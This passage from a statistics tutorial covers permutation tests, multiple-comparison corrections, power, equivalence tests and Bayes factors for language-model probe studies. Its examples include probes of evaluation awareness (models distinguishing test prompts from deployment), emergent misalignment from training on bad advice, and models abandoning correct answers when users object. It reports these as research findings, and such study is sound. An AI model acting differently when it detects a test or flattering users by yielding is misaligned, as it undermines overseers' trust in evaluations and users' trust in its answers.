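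where W and B are d × d matrices that describe the variation within and between the groups, and det is the determinant. With 200 prompts in four cells, W has a rank of at most 196. In 4,096 dimensions, both determinants are then zero and Λ is undefined. Reducing the activations to a few principal components, the directions in which they vary most, makes the calculation possible. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does this before fitting its probes, going from 2,048 numbers to 16. However, the reduction can discard a direction that separates the classes but has little variance. And a MANOVA on condition would only test whether the average activations are equal, which they practically never are.

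### Follow-up comparisons

With more than two conditions, a significant F doesn't show which conditions differ. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a one-way ANOVA on an index computed from GPT-2's activations in five conditions. Five conditions make ten pairs. If there were no differences and the tests of the ten pairs were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 40%.

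Holm's correction keeps this chance at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the first result is significant. The second p-value is above its threshold, so the procedure stops there and the third result is not significant either, even though 0.040 is below 0.05. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), prompt style had a significant effect on three of five tasks before Holm's correction and on two afterwards.

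The study of GPT-2 used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead, as did Martorell and Bianchi. This correction limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. It is less strict and suits a broad search better than a test of one specific claim.

After a significant interaction, the follow-up comparisons should be between gaps. With two classes and three conditions, the six cells form 15 pairs, but there are only three comparisons between gaps: A with B, A with C, and B with C. *Interaction effect* criticises neuroscience studies for reducing interactions to comparisons between individual cells. Finding that correct answers score higher in A than in B, for example, doesn't show that the gap has changed, since wrong answers may have moved by the same amount. Comparing only the gaps also raises Holm's first threshold from 0.0033 to 0.017. But the count m has to include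 every comparison the researcher would have reported if significant, including the same comparison at other layers.

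## Permutation tests, independent units and the choice of layer

An F test's p-value comes from a formula for how much F varies by chance. Many statistics in probe studies, such as the AUROC at the best of 32 layers, have no such formula. A permutation test estimates the chance variation by rerunning the analysis on shuffled labels. It makes few assumptions about the scores, but its p-value is valid only if the researcher shuffles the right units and repeats every step that depended on the labels.

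### Shuffle, refit, compare

Suppose a condition probe has a cross-validated AUROC of 0.70 on a set of prompts. To test it, the researcher:

1. shuffles the condition labels among the prompts, keeping the number in each condition the same
2. fits the probe again on the shuffled labels, including any search for λ
3. computes the held-out AUROC against the shuffled labels
4. repeats these steps B times and counts the shuffles that reach 0.70 or more

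The p-value is then

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so p is never zero. If 20 of 9,999 shuffles reach 0.70, p is 21/10,000, or 0.0021. Ojala and Garriga noted that computational biologists already used this kind of test extensively (*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, 2010).

The earlier example with twelve prompts and 495 labellings was also a permutation test, but it skipped step 2 because the probe came from other data. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that keeping the classifier fixed tests whether that one classifier does better than chance, while refitting it tests whether any classifier that does so can be learned. Researchers therefore don't need to refit a frozen probe, but they do need to refit a probe that they fit and test on the same prompts by cross-validation.

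Refitting a probe thousands of times can be slow. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, avoids this by using ridge regression, which fits a linear probe to labels of +1 and −1 by minimising the squared error plus an L2 penalty of strength λ. The held-out scores are then a matrix multiplied by the list of labels. The matrix depends only on the activations, the folds and λ, so as long as λ stays fixed, each shuffle of the labels takes one multiplication. With 1,000 items per set and 2,048 numbers per activation, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds. Braun estimates that refitting for each shuffle would have taken 1.9 hours.

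### What to shuffle

Shuffling is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every shuffled assignment would have been as likely as the real one if the null hypothesis were true. When a condition belongs to a whole task or template, all of its prompts share one label. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts would split each template between conditions, which the real study could never have done. The researcher has to shuffle labels between whole tasks or templates instead. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) applies the same rule to medical data with many recordings per person by shuffling diagnoses between people.

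In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) took 100 questions from each of 16 MMLU subjects and, as a negative control, divided the subjects alphabetically into two groups of eight. They fitted probes on OLMo 3 7B to predict which group a question came from. They scored the probes by macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which is about 0.5 by chance.

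| Training and test questions | What they shuffled | Macro-F1 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same 16 subjects | Single questions | 0.802 | 0.0001 |
| From different subjects | Whole subjects | 0.574 | 0.228 |

The first probe could succeed by identifying each question's subject and memorising that subject's group, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. Shuffling single questions broke the link between subject and group, so none of the 9,999 shuffled probes could do this, and p was the smallest value possible with that many shuffles. The two rows differ in both the split and the shuffling. Shuffling whole subjects would probably have removed the significance without a change to the split, because a probe can memorise one division of 16 subjects about as well as another. The score of 0.802 would still have been misleading.

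Minimal pairs need a different shuffle, which swaps the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. With n pairs, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of swaps. Robbani (2026) took this approach in *Readable, Faithful, Used* when replacing the activations for one demographic identity with those for another. Each test had 12 pairs of identities and 20 questions per pair. Questions about the same pair aren't independent, so Robbani swapped the labels for all 20 together, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 patterns.

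To test whether discriminability differs between conditions, the researcher should shuffle the condition labels and keep the class labels fixed. Shuffling the class labels would only test whether the probe beats chance. For a frozen probe with the same items in both conditions, each shuffle swaps the A and B scores of randomly chosen items and recomputes the difference in AUROC. This tests the null hypothesis that the condition doesn't affect the scores at all, which is false even if the condition only shifts every score by the same amount. A large shift makes the shuffled differences more variable, so it can hide a real change in discriminability. The shift can be removed by computing the midpoint between the two class means in each condition and subtracting it from that condition's scores, although the test is then only approximate.

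### How few units limit the p-value

There are C(16, 8) = 12,870 ways to put 16 tasks into two labelled groups of eight. Swapping the two group names doesn't change a refitted probe's accuracy or macro-F1, so every labelling ties with the one that has the names swapped. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/12,870, or about 0.00016. With ten tasks split five and five, there are 252 labellings and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

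| Tasks or templates per condition | Labellings | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000011 |

A study with three templates per condition can't reach p < 0.05, however well the probe does and however many prompts each template has. The smallest possible p-value is half as large for a frozen probe's AUROC as for a statistic that stays the same when the condition names are swapped, because swapping them turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) gives the general limit as 1/M for M distinct labellings.

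### The best of many layers

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best result. This makes false positives more likely, as multiple follow-up comparisons do. If 32 layers were independent and each was tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 81%. The true chance is lower because neighbouring layers are correlated, by an amount that depends on the model and the prompts.

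The maximum statistic accounts for choosing the best layer after seeing the results. In each shuffle, the researcher uses the same shuffled labels at every layer, refits all the probes and keeps only the highest AUROC. The researcher then compares the best real AUROC with these maxima to get the p-value. Suppose held-out AUROCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single layer chosen in advance would then need an AUROC of about 0.58 for p < 0.05. The best of 32 layers would need about 0.65 if the layers were independent, and something in between if they are correlated. If the researcher also searched over token positions or training sets, the maximum has to include those too.

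Researchers sometimes select the layer with one measure and report the result with another. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad selected the place in the model where the two groups' averages were furthest apart relative to their spread, then reported a probe's macro-F1 there. For each of the 12,870 labellings, they made new folds, selected the place again and refitted the probe. When they divided the subjects into knowledge and reasoning instead of alphabetically, p was at most 0.0042 in all five models, though the prompt text predicted the groups nearly as well.

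Repeating the selection for each shuffle corrects the p-value, but the winning score is still too high. Robbani searched Mistral-7B for places where the distances between activations for demographic groups match the differences between those groups' survey answers. The search included 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. When the group labels were shuffled, the best head's correlation still had a 95th percentile between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on which demographic attributes defined the groups.

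For groups defined by race and religion, the best real head had a correlation of 0.45 (p = 0.0155 with the maximum statistic). Robbani then chose the head on three prompt templates and scored it on a fourth, or chose it on half of the groups and scored it on the rest. The held-out correlations were only 0.21 and 0.32. For age and political party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6. A study that selects a layer should report both the p-value and the held-out estimate, since the first tests whether there is an effect in any layer and the second indicates its size.

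A significant maximum doesn't show which layers differ. To identify them, the researcher can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the p-values of all m layers. This means sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, finding the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and counting the first k as significant.

With few tasks, it can be impossible for any result to remain significant after correcting for the number of places tested. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad recorded activations at three points in each layer, or 96 places in a model with 32 layers. With five tasks per group, no p-value can be below 1/126, or about 0.008. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, no place can then be significant unless at least 16 are. Under Holm's correction, no place can be significant at all, because the smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.05/96, or about 0.0005.

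The two approaches can also disagree. With the 16 knowledge and reasoning subjects, 90 of the 96 places in OLMo were significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but the maximum statistic gave p = 0.072. The maximum is good for detecting a strong difference in one place, but weak differences in many places barely raise it. Comparing the count of 90 with the counts from all other labellings gave p = 0.0016, though the 90 results aren't separate findings. A researcher has to choose between these tests in advance, because picking the one with the smaller p-value would be another selection.

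The best layer's position is often less certain than its score. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reported that the layer that best separates evaluation from deployment prompts shifts with model size. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst, because the AUROC is nearly flat around its peak. Noël concludes that the depth may well shift with size but that this measurement can't show it. Reporting how often each layer ranks first across resamples would show this uncertainty.

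### The prompts that build the probe

Changing only the deployment text can change the trend with model size, as three of Noël's 36 combinations of wordings show. All three use the same evaluation text, about a supervised trial. Each score below is again the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
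|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| A model that serves an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Because a correlation over four models is normally too noisy to interpret, Noël divided the test prompts into random halves and estimated all 36 trends in each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the variation between wordings wasn't due to the choice of test prompts. Both positive and negative trends also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

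A permutation test on the test prompts can't reveal this problem, because every shuffle uses a probe built from the same wording. The remedy is to use more wordings and report the score for each. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably takes about nine wordings, assuming the models differ as much as published scores suggest. A researcher who reports the best of many wordings also has to repeat that selection in every shuffle, as with layers.

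However, shuffling can test whether the labels on the construction prompts matter. Manek's probe direction is the average difference between the evaluation and deployment versions of 203 prompts. Noël swapped the two versions in randomly chosen pairs, recomputed the direction and scored it on the same SAD prompts, repeating this 200 times for each model. The swaps remove any consistent link with evaluation, yet across four models and two prompt formats, the average score of these directions was 70% to 116% of the published score.

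The published score for the smallest Qwen2.5 model was 0.211. The swapped directions averaged 0.148 with one format, which puts the published score 2.07 standard deviations above their mean, and 0.206 with the other, which puts it 0.18 standard deviations above. The released code contains both formats, with no record of which one produced the published numbers.

The swapped directions score this well partly because the score ignores the sign and uses the best layer, and partly because the SAD prompts differ in format. Shuffling the labels of the SAD prompts instead would probably have made even the swapped directions look significant.

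One result that Noël's corrections did not overturn is the correlation of 0.600 between score and model size that *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported over 15 models. After subtracting the part of each score that comes from choosing the best layer, Noël still found a correlation of 0.561. The check with swapped labels has not been done, because it would have needed the original construction prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

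Some choices are hard to include in a shuffle because nobody records them. Noël wrote 12 versions of the probing procedure that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers entered the maximum, which tokens the average left out and how the prompt file encoded line breaks. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other factor. Noël also admits to once changing a decision threshold after seeing the result, which reversed the verdict, and then restoring the original. The best protection is to settle the whole procedure in code before looking at the results.

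### A correction with its own error

Braun's study of benchmark contamination shows what can happen when a permutation test leaves out one step. Contamination means that test questions were in a model's training data. At each layer, a probe is trained to distinguish suspect items, which may have been in that data, from reference items believed not to have been. The text of the two sets can also differ for other reasons, so the probe's accuracy alone isn't evidence of contamination.

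Subtracting the accuracy of a text-only baseline did not solve the problem in Braun's simulations. With no contamination present, the largest difference over layers was significant 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The baseline became less accurate when it had more features to fit from the same number of items, which made the probe look better by comparison.

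Braun therefore compares the layers with each other:

T = Σ w_ℓ · (BA_ℓ − BA_ℓ^placebo)

Here BA_ℓ is the probe's balanced accuracy at layer ℓ. The weights w_ℓ add up to zero, so anything that raises accuracy equally at all layers cancels. But differences in the text can also be easier to detect at some layers than at others. To estimate this pattern, Braun divides some of the reference items into two groups that differ in a surface feature and fits probes to tell the groups apart. Their balanced accuracy at layer ℓ is BA_ℓ^placebo, which can't reflect contamination if the reference items are new to the model.

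One way to estimate how much T varies by chance is a bootstrap that resamples the items but keeps the fitted probes. This misses part of the chance variation, because it varies which items the probes are scored on but not which items they were trained on. If these two sources of variation had the same variance, the standard error would be too small by a factor of √2, and a one-sided test at a nominal level of 5% would reject a true null hypothesis about 12% of the time. The problem was smaller in Braun's simulations without contamination, where the bootstrap rejected the null hypothesis 3.0% to 8.7% of the time at a nominal level of 5%, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% for a permutation test that refitted the probes. With 40 to 60 simulated datasets per setting, a rate of 8.7% isn't clearly above 5%, so the argument about the missing variance is stronger evidence than the simulated rates.

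Braun then tested models that Oren and colleagues had trained on data containing a random part of PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The inserted and withheld items came from a random split, so they are exchangeable by design. (On WikiMIA, a collection in which the two sets come from different dates, a classifier that never used the tested model's later layers was 86% accurate, and Braun gave no verdict.) The results for PIQA were:

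| Times inserted | Text given to the probe | T | p with the correction fixed | p with its error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full item | 0.0035 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.0049 | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full item | 0.0108 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The result with p = 0.0075 would have remained significant under Holm's correction for four tests, because the first threshold is 0.0125. But it was suspicious because it came from items inserted 7 times, while items inserted 50 times gave nothing significant. It also wasn't significant before the placebo correction, and T had the opposite sign when the probe received only the question.

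The permutation test had refitted the probes in every shuffle but had used the same placebo correction throughout. That correction depends on a random split of the reference items. Braun estimated it again with eight different splits, and its standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled statistics. To include this error, Braun added a random number with the correction's standard deviation to each shuffled statistic. If the original standard deviation is σ, the new one is

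σ · √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65σ

On a bell curve, p = 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations above zero. Dividing that by 1.65 gives 1.48, or a p-value of about 0.07. Braun's calculation gave 0.0745, and the study reports no evidence of contamination in any of the four tests.

The new p-value is uncertain. A standard deviation estimated from eight values is typically off by about a quarter, which could put p between about 0.04 and 0.10. Braun also assumes that the correction's error is independent of the rest of T, which is doubtful because both use some of the same reference items. Braun suggests nested resampling but did not run it. This would repeat the placebo estimate within the resampling instead of adding artificial noise.

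## How large an effect a non-significant result rules out

None of Braun's four tests on PIQA found significant evidence of contamination, although the models' training data did contain some of the items. A non-significant result can mean there is no effect or the test was too weak to detect one. It becomes informative once the researcher calculates how large an effect it rules out.

### Power

Suppose a frozen condition probe classifies 100 independent held-out prompts, 50 from each condition, and assigns about half of them to each class. If its scores are unrelated to the condition, each classification has a 50% chance of being correct. The probability of at least 58 correct is then 6.7%, and the probability of at least 59 is 4.4%, so 59 correct is the lowest significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

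A probe with a true accuracy of 55% gets 59 or more correct only about 24% of the time. Three out of four such studies would therefore find no significant difference even though one exists. Raising the power to 80% takes roughly

n = [(1.645 · 0.5 + 0.842 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 616 prompts

where 95% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.645 and 80% lies below 0.842. The 0.05 in the denominator is the probe's advantage over chance. Halving that advantage roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 2,470 prompts.

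With only 100 prompts, the test has 80% power when the true accuracy is about 63%. Its minimum detectable effect is therefore about 13 points above chance, and it will often miss smaller effects.

AUROC makes better use of the same prompts because it uses the full ranking of the scores. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves with equal spread, an accuracy of 55% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. Detecting this effect with 80% power takes about 415 prompts with AUROC, compared with 616 with accuracy. Both calculations assume that prompts are independent, so 616 prompts from ten templates can have far less power than the formula suggests.

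The effect size in a power calculation has to come from a source other than the result itself. Some researchers use the effect they observed, but the resulting "observed power" is determined by the p-value and adds no new information. For example, a result exactly at the significance threshold always has an observed power of about 50%.

With a small sample, a useless probe can also score well above 50% by chance. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, warned that a theoretical chance level such as 50% strictly applies only to an infinite number of samples. They were writing about brain-signal classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to probes. To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, a probe must get at least 15 out of 20 correct (75%), 26 out of 40 (65%) or 527 out of 1,000 (52.7%).

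For example, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used probes to detect whether someone had altered a model's activations. Ferrara refitted each probe 200 times on shuffled labels and tested each refit on 48 held-out examples. The 95th percentile of the shuffled-label accuracies was 62.5%.

### Confidence intervals

If the probe gets 52 of the 100 prompts right, the one-sided p-value is 0.38. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 42% to 62%. The result is compatible with a probe that has learned nothing, but also with one that is right 60% of the time.

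The same 52% means something different in a larger study:

| Prompts | 95% interval | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% to 62% | No effect, or a fairly large one |
| 1,000 | 49% to 55% | No effect, or a small one |
| 10,000 | 51% to 53% | Only a small effect |

Intervals are just as useful for differences between conditions. In the earlier example with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.57, each with a standard error of 0.05, the difference had a p-value of 0.48 and a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.19. The probe's AUROC could therefore be 0.19 higher in one condition than in the other, so the p-value doesn't show that the probe works equally well in both.

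### Equivalence tests

In an equivalence test, the researcher first fixes a margin δ, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as δ in either direction, rather than zero as in a standard test, so the researcher needs evidence to conclude that the effect is smaller than δ.

The standard method uses two one-sided tests. Let θ̂ be the estimated effect, such as accuracy minus 50% or the difference between two AUROCs, and let SE be its standard error. The effect is equivalent to zero at the 5% level if

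(θ̂ + δ) / SE > 1.645 and (δ − θ̂) / SE > 1.645

The first inequality rules out effects of −δ or below, and the second rules out effects of +δ or above. Both hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests uses a 5% level. The tests need no correction for multiple testing because both have to succeed.

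For accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5/√n. With a margin of 5 points and an observed accuracy of exactly 50%, the test succeeds if

n ≥ (1.645 · 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 271 prompts

If the observed accuracy is 52%, only 3 points remain between the estimate and the margin at 55%. The test succeeds only if 1.645 standard errors fit within those 3 points, which takes about 752 prompts. With 100 prompts the test can't succeed, because 1.645 standard errors is 8.2 points, more than the full 5-point margin.

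A study with 271 prompts would almost certainly fail to show equivalence too, since it would need an observed accuracy of exactly 50%. To have an 80% probability of showing equivalence when the probe is truly at chance, the study needs about 857 prompts, more than the 616 needed to detect a true accuracy of 55%.

Ferrara used a variant that doesn't require a margin in advance. Solving the inequalities for δ gives the tightest margin the data support:

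δ_min = |θ̂| + 1.645 · SE

For the probe with 52 correct out of 100, the largest effect the result doesn't rule out is 2 + 8.2, or about 10 points. Readers can then decide whether an effect that large would matter.

Ferrara's main experiment measured models' answers, but the statistics are the same as for a probe. Ferrara altered the activations of language models at layer 16 and asked the models whether anything in their computation had changed. Sham runs used the same questions with unaltered activations. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007.

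This estimate is 0.07 percentage points above chance. The test ruled out an advantage of 0.11 points (p < 0.05) and one of 0.15 points (p < 0.0001), but not one of 0.10 points (p = 0.081). The 95% confidence interval for d′, a related measure of discrimination, also excluded zero. The effect was therefore both significantly different from zero and equivalent to zero within 0.11 points, which is possible because a large enough study can show that an effect exists and that it is negligible.

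The bound of 0.15 points covers only sampling error. When a model gave an answer that the software couldn't interpret, Ferrara dropped the pair. Counting such answers as reports of no change, which Ferrara considers equally defensible, moved d′ from 0.0039 to −0.1217. The data therefore don't support a bound this tight under both scoring rules.

A tight bound on one outcome also may not apply to another. Qwen2.5-7B, which supplied about two thirds of the pairs, almost always answered that nothing had changed. Answers that vary this little give an AUROC very close to 0.5 with a tiny standard error. But the model's confidence in its answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

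### Choosing the margin

The right margin depends on how the researcher would use the result. Suppose a safety team wants a probe to flag dangerous prompts with a false alarm rate of 1%. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would catch only 1.6% of the dangerous prompts, which for this purpose is practically equivalent to chance. But an AUROC of 0.55 might matter a great deal to a researcher asking whether a linear probe can detect any trace of being tested in a model's activations.

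A researcher can also set the margin by separately measuring how much rewording prompts without changing their meaning shifts the AUROC. If the typical shift is 0.03, the margin could be 0.03, since a difference of 0.01 between test-like and deployment-like prompts would be hard to attribute to the idea of being tested.

A margin can also be a fraction of a known effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied how training a model on bad advice in one domain makes it give harmful answers in others. In one experiment, Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad training data over four domains and measured whether the domains reinforced each other. Before running it, Nadaf decided that an interaction would count as substantial if it reached 40% of the effect of training on a single domain. The measured interaction was clearly above zero, but it was only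 about a tenth of the single-domain effect and so did not count as substantial.

Another of Nadaf's experiments shows why the unit of inference matters when testing for equivalence. It tested whether an edit could reduce a model's broad tendency towards harmful answers more than its ability to portray a harmful character. The difference between the two reductions was −0.23 in standardised units (p = 0.43). The confidence interval fell within Nadaf's pre-specified equivalence band when individual test items were the observations.

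However, the 195 items that measured the broad tendency came from only 75 distinct prompts. When Nadaf used prompts as the observations, the estimate became −0.30, the interval extended beyond the band, and the minimum detectable effect was larger than the band. Nadaf therefore reports only a failure to reject the null hypothesis, not equivalence. Treating related items as independent, which produces false discoveries in an ordinary test, produces false claims that an effect is absent in an equivalence test.

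The margin shouldn't depend on how many prompts the researcher could run. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models give up an answer when a user objects. In one comparison, they moved a request for a concise answer from the user's objection into the original question. For Qwen3-4B, this raised the rate of giving in by 0.7 points over 196 questions. They had fixed a margin of 4.5 points in advance, and the equivalence test gave p = 0.0415.

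They call this a confirmed null, though it barely qualifies. The p-value implies a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 90% interval from roughly −2.9 to 4.3. When the objection also named an alternative answer, moving the request lowered the rate by 4.8 points (p = 0.26), which is outside the margin. In a multiple-choice version with fewer questions, they used a margin of 15.2 points because the sample was smaller. A margin chosen this way reflects the precision of the test and is no reason to think a 15-point change is unimportant.

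### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | alternative)

A Bayes factor (BF₀₁) of 5 means the data are five times as probable under the null hypothesis of no effect as under the alternative. A reader's odds on the null hypothesis after the study should be their earlier odds multiplied by BF₀₁. A Bayes factor can therefore be evidence for the null hypothesis, which a p-value cannot.

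The hypothesis that there is an effect gives no probability for the data until someone specifies how large the effect might be, so it needs a prior, a distribution over possible effect sizes. For 52 correct out of 100, the null hypothesis gives a probability of 0.0735. If the prior makes every true accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely, each number of correct answers from 0 to 100 has a probability of 1/101. The Bayes factor is then 0.0735 · 101 = 7.4 in favour of no effect.

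Other alternatives give very different answers for the same data:

| True accuracy under the alternative | BF₀₁ |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 7.4 |
| Anywhere from 50% to 100% | 5.7 |
| Anywhere from 50% to 60% | 1.2 |
| Exactly 55% | 1.1 |

The wide alternatives fit the data poorly because they put most of their probability on accuracies such as 90%, which the data clearly contradict. Comparing the null hypothesis with them therefore favors the null hypothesis, but gives no reason to prefer 50% to 55%. Someone who started with even odds would end up 88% confident in the null hypothesis with the first alternative and 55% confident with the third.

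Gupta and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of 11.89 for their 0.7-point effect. Their standard error implies that the differences for individual questions have a standard deviation of about 31 points. A common default prior puts half its probability on effects larger than 0.707 standard deviations in either direction, or 22 points here. This prior gives a Bayes factor of about 12, so they probably used it. A similar prior with half its probability beyond 5 points would give a Bayes factor of only about 3.

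The data are strong evidence against an effect of 20 or 30 points, but much weaker evidence against one of 3 or 4. A researcher who reports a Bayes factor should therefore state the prior and show the result for at least one narrower alternative.

### Adding a known signal

Power formulas work for a frozen probe with a simple statistic, but not for a procedure that selects a layer, subtracts a text baseline and refits the probe for thousands of shuffles. The researcher can instead test such a procedure on data that contain a known signal.

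A simple positive control is a case where the effect is obvious. Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report altered activations and tested it on alterations it hadn't seen in training. The trained copy correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. If the true error rate were e, the probability of no errors in 100 runs would be (1 − e)¹⁰⁰, which is below 5% when e is above 3%. This result shows that the scoring procedure can detect a strong signal, but not whether it could detect a weak one.

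Signal injection addresses this by adding signals of different sizes. The researcher picks a direction v of length one and shifts the activations of one group:

h′ = h + a · σ_v · v

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the activations along v and a is the size of the shift in standard deviations. The researcher then reruns the whole analysis and records whether it finds a significant effect. Repeating this with many directions and several values of a gives an estimate of power for each size of signal.

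The researcher has to inject the signal before every step that could remove or miss it. If the researcher adds it after choosing the layer, for example, the test can't show whether the procedure would have chosen a layer with that signal. The number of directions tested also limits how precisely the researcher can estimate the analysis's power. If the analysis detects none of ten injected signals, its true power could still be as high as 26%, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ is about 5%.

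### Knowledge and reasoning in five models

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad combined several of these checks to test whether language models have a shared internal signature for knowledge questions as opposed to reasoning questions. The knowledge group had eight MMLU subjects, such as anatomy and world history, and the reasoning group had eight others, such as formal logic and abstract algebra.

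The permutation tests described earlier showed that probes on the activations recovered the labels in all five models. To find out whether the activations added anything to the prompt's text, the researchers reduced the activations and counts of short character sequences to 64 numbers each per prompt, then fitted the same kind of classifier to each set. The text classifier's macro-F1 was 0.755, and they tested how much better the activation classifier did.

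| Model | Macro-F1 of original probe | Advantage over text | p for advantage | 95th percentile with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.781 | 0.048 | 0.290 | 0.108 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.177 | 0.112 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.805 | 0.047 | 0.291 | 0.123 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.796 | 0.017 | 0.440 | 0.112 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.805 | 0.051 | 0.297 | 0.129 |

(The original probe used more than 64 numbers, so the advantage isn't simply its score minus 0.755.)

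The advantage was positive in all five models but not significant in any of them. The models share the same questions, labels and text classifier, so their errors are probably correlated, which makes five positive results more likely to occur by chance. The average advantage with shuffled labels was also slightly above zero, at 0.006 to 0.017.

The shuffled advantages had standard deviations of 0.057 to 0.067. If we treat these as rough standard errors, the tightest equivalence margin is between 0.13 and 0.18, depending on the model, so the results rule out advantages larger than that. A test at the 5% level would have 80% power if the true advantage were about 0.15, which would mean a macro-F1 of roughly 0.90 for the activations. The preset level was 1%, which requires an even larger advantage, so a moderate advantage over the text could easily have gone undetected.

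They also regressed the 64 text features out of the activations, much as Sahoo and colleagues had done with format. The probe's macro-F1 fell to between 0.613 and 0.698, with p-values from 0.012 to 0.066. Four of the five p-values were below the conventional 0.05, but none was below 0.01, and none would survive Holm's correction over the five models. This is weak evidence for a signal beyond the text, and it isn't evidence that there is none.

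To measure the power of this adjusted analysis, they split the 16 subjects into two arbitrary groups and injected signals at one fixed location in OLMo. The last column below gives the accuracy a classifier would have if given the injected direction, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Shift in standard deviations | Detected at p < 0.01 | Average macro-F1 | Accuracy with known direction |
|---|---|---|---|
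| 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 0.475 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 0.483 | 69% |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 0.513 | 84% |
| 4 | 5 of 10 | 0.724 | 98% |

At two standard deviations, the injected direction would classify 84% of the questions correctly, but the analysis detected the signal in none of the ten attempts. Even at four standard deviations, it detected only half of the signals. One likely reason is that the probe has only 16 subjects to learn from and must separate the injected direction from all the other differences between subjects. The analysis also keeps only the principal components that explain 95% of the variance, which can discard part of a signal in a random direction.

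The full procedure, which selects the location and compares activations with text, did even worse. The researchers added an artificial location with an injected signal to OLMo's real ones, this time using the alphabetical split. In ten attempts at each size of shift, the procedure never selected the artificial location or detected the signal, even when the shift was four standard deviations.

The selection rule explains much of this failure. It picks the location with the highest value of

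R = (squared distance between the group averages) / (sum of the two groups' total variances)

The variances are summed over all directions. For activations of d numbers, a shift of size a, measured in standard deviations, along a random direction typically adds about a²/(2d) to R. With a = 4 and d = 4,096, this is 0.002, whereas OLMo's best real location for knowledge and reasoning had an R of 0.221. A shift this large separates the groups almost perfectly, yet it can have practically no effect on which location the procedure selects.

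A real signal might lie along a direction with more variance, where the same shift in standard deviations would raise R by more. The injection results therefore don't give the study's power to detect every kind of signal, but they do show that it can miss very strong ones. The researchers also tried selection rules that account for the variance in each direction, and these led to a different location in all 15 combinations of model and setting. The advantage over text might have been larger at one of those locations.

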